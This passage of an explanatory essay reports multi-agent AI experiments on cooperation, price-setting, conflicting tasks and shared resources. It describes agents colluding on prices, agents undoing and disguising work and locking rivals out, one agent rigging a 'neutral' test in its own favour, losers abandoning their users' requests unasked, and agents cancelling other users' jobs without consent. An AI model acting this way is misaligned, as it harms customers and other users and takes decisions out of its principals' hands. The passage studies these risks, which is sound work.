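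Small groups also give cooperators a better chance of meeting only each other. If half of all users give cooperative instructions, one in 16 groups of four will consist entirely of cooperators, and others will notice their high earnings and copy their instructions. With groups of 64, this would happen about once in 2 × 10¹⁹ groups. In the earlier model of neighbouring groups, copying successful outsiders spread the better norm because people in the better group mostly dealt with each other and visibly prospered. Here, large groups form anew for each game, so selfish users receive nearly the same benefits as cooperators and keep what they would have contributed.

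This experiment covers reliability as well as quality, because it also shows which outcomes imitation leads to. But the simulated agents could not talk, recognise one another or build reputations, and users cared only about payoffs. Willis and colleagues present the results as signs of risk, not forecasts, and suggest that large groups of agents will need institutions that support cooperation.

### Matching prices without a private channel

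The same pursuit of profit can produce cooperation that harms outsiders. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes pricing games in which three to eight agents had the same wholesale price and instructions to maximise their own profit. Agents with a private channel began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public board of listings.

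Removing the private channel may not help because the threat of a price war can be enough to keep prices high, as in the earlier example of two firms. Those firms needed at least an even chance of another round. If n sellers share the profit equally, each has less to lose from a price war, so the chance must be at least 1 − 1/n, which is two-thirds for three sellers and seven-eighths for eight. A public board makes the arrangement easier to sustain because everyone can see a price cut at once.

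Matching prices don't prove collusion, because sellers in full competition would also end up with identical prices, close to the wholesale price. Anthropic says that the agents colluded in both cases, but gives no figures for how far above the wholesale price they settled without a private channel. The experiment shows that agents can coordinate through public information, but doesn't measure how much customers lose or how often agents collude. It is also a warning for designers who judge agents by how well they cooperate, because the pricing agents cooperated very well.

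### Truces and tournaments

Anthropic also tested agents whose instructions could not all be carried out. Three copies of the same model were each told to convert the same program into a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The agents soon concluded that somebody was obstructing them on purpose. They undid one another's work, protected their own and sometimes disguised what they were doing. In many runs, one agent ended the conflict by locking the others out.

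Anthropic ran this test 120 times with each model. With Mythos 5, one of its most capable models, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the successful runs, the agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions, apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to decide. But the more capable models often locked the others out before agreeing to a truce.

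In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents agreed to test how well the program performed in each language and let the winner take over. Like the public coin in the game of chicken, the test decides who yields and so prevents a crash. A coin favours nobody, but in one run an agent looked for tests that would seem neutral but probably favour its own language. The losers still accepted the result and abandoned what their users had asked for.

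This experiment measures how reliably agents reach a settlement, but not how good the settlement is. A truce that refers the dispute to a person delays the work but lets the users decide. A tournament gets the work done but gives one user everything and the other two nothing. Which norm is better depends on what the users would have agreed to, and the agents in the tournament did not ask them.

### Four resources that agents had to share

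In most shared work, agents' tasks compete but can be reconciled. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied such cases with five recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. It compared giving each user a separate agent with having one agent, the coordinator, serve every user. The settings were a budget for running AI jobs, a queue for adding code to a shared project, a clinic's full calendar, and group orders or bookings.

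Separate agents did worse in all four settings, even when they could message each other. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 in the first three. The budget and queue figures are shares of the highest possible value. A clinic case counts as a success if an urgent patient gets an appointment in time and the clinic rebooks the patient who had to give up the slot.

| Setting | Separate agents | Coordinator | What helped | Separate agents with that help |
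|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget | 30% | 64% | A lead agent that ranks jobs by value | Better than the coordinator, except in the largest groups |
| Code queue | 81% | 92% | A known order of priority, with the last item dropped | 97% |
| Clinic calendar | 70.5% | 84.3% | Instructions to book a visit the same day, use information from other callers and book before ending the call | 95.3% |

With the shared budget, larger groups did worse partly because fewer agents acted at all. When the number of users rose from four to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%, or fewer than two agents in a typical group of sixteen. Paliskara and colleagues suggest that nobody took responsibility for setting priorities, which would explain why appointing a lead helped.

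Group orders needed a different fix. In each case one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as separate agents did. The request was nearly always sent to the agent placing the order, but that agent had received it before ordering in only 47% to 67% of cases. Letting only a lead place the order made almost no difference. A check in the ordering system that made the agent read all its messages first did help. When Paliskara and colleagues reran cases in which Opus 5 agents had failed, 73% succeeded with this check, compared with 46% without any change. Written rules against ordering too early also helped, but the agents still did much worse than the coordinator.

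More communication does not always help. In the clinic cases tested both ways, Opus 5 agents succeeded 81% of the time when they could not message each other and 69.5% when they could. Without messaging, they still had shared patient notes and a common calendar, which gave them many of the signals they needed.

These experiments measure quality directly, but their scores depend on the choice of welfare function. In the budget setting, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value, but Opus 5 shared the results more evenly among users than Sonnet 5 or the GPT models did. A norm against interfering with other users' jobs might therefore lower total value but still be better by another standard, such as how evenly results are shared or how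 much control users keep over their own work.

The agents also didn't know the values used for scoring, and each had instructions from only one user, so a low group score doesn't prove that an agent served its own user badly. But the lead agents were explicitly told to produce the most value overall, so part of a lead's contribution was to give the group a welfare function.

### Invented stakes and identical agents

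These experiments used invented patients, shoppers and researchers. Agents that work for real users will have longer histories and different information, and Anthropic expects them to act less alike than its test agents did. But Anthropic designed the conflict over programming languages after seeing similar behaviour in real use.

The similarity of the agents is a more serious limitation, because most of these experiments used groups of copies. In one of Anthropic's tests, 18 of 30 agents gave a part of their project the same name, "mvp-game-loop", without agreeing on it. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same moment. In another test, agents sharing a system with limited capacity all tried to get their own jobs through by sending constant requests. The system accepted 117 of the 2.4 million requests in one run.

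Such similarity can make an equilibrium end much sooner than the earlier calculations implied. When the 100 stag hunters each made mistakes independently 1% of the time, they had about one chance in 10²⁷ per hunt of leaving the better equilibrium. If they are all copies that make the same mistake at the same time, the chance is one in 100. They could leave the worse equilibrium just as easily. Mixing several models would make joint mistakes rarer, but the group would also lose some of the shared preferences that let copies agree on a name so quickly.
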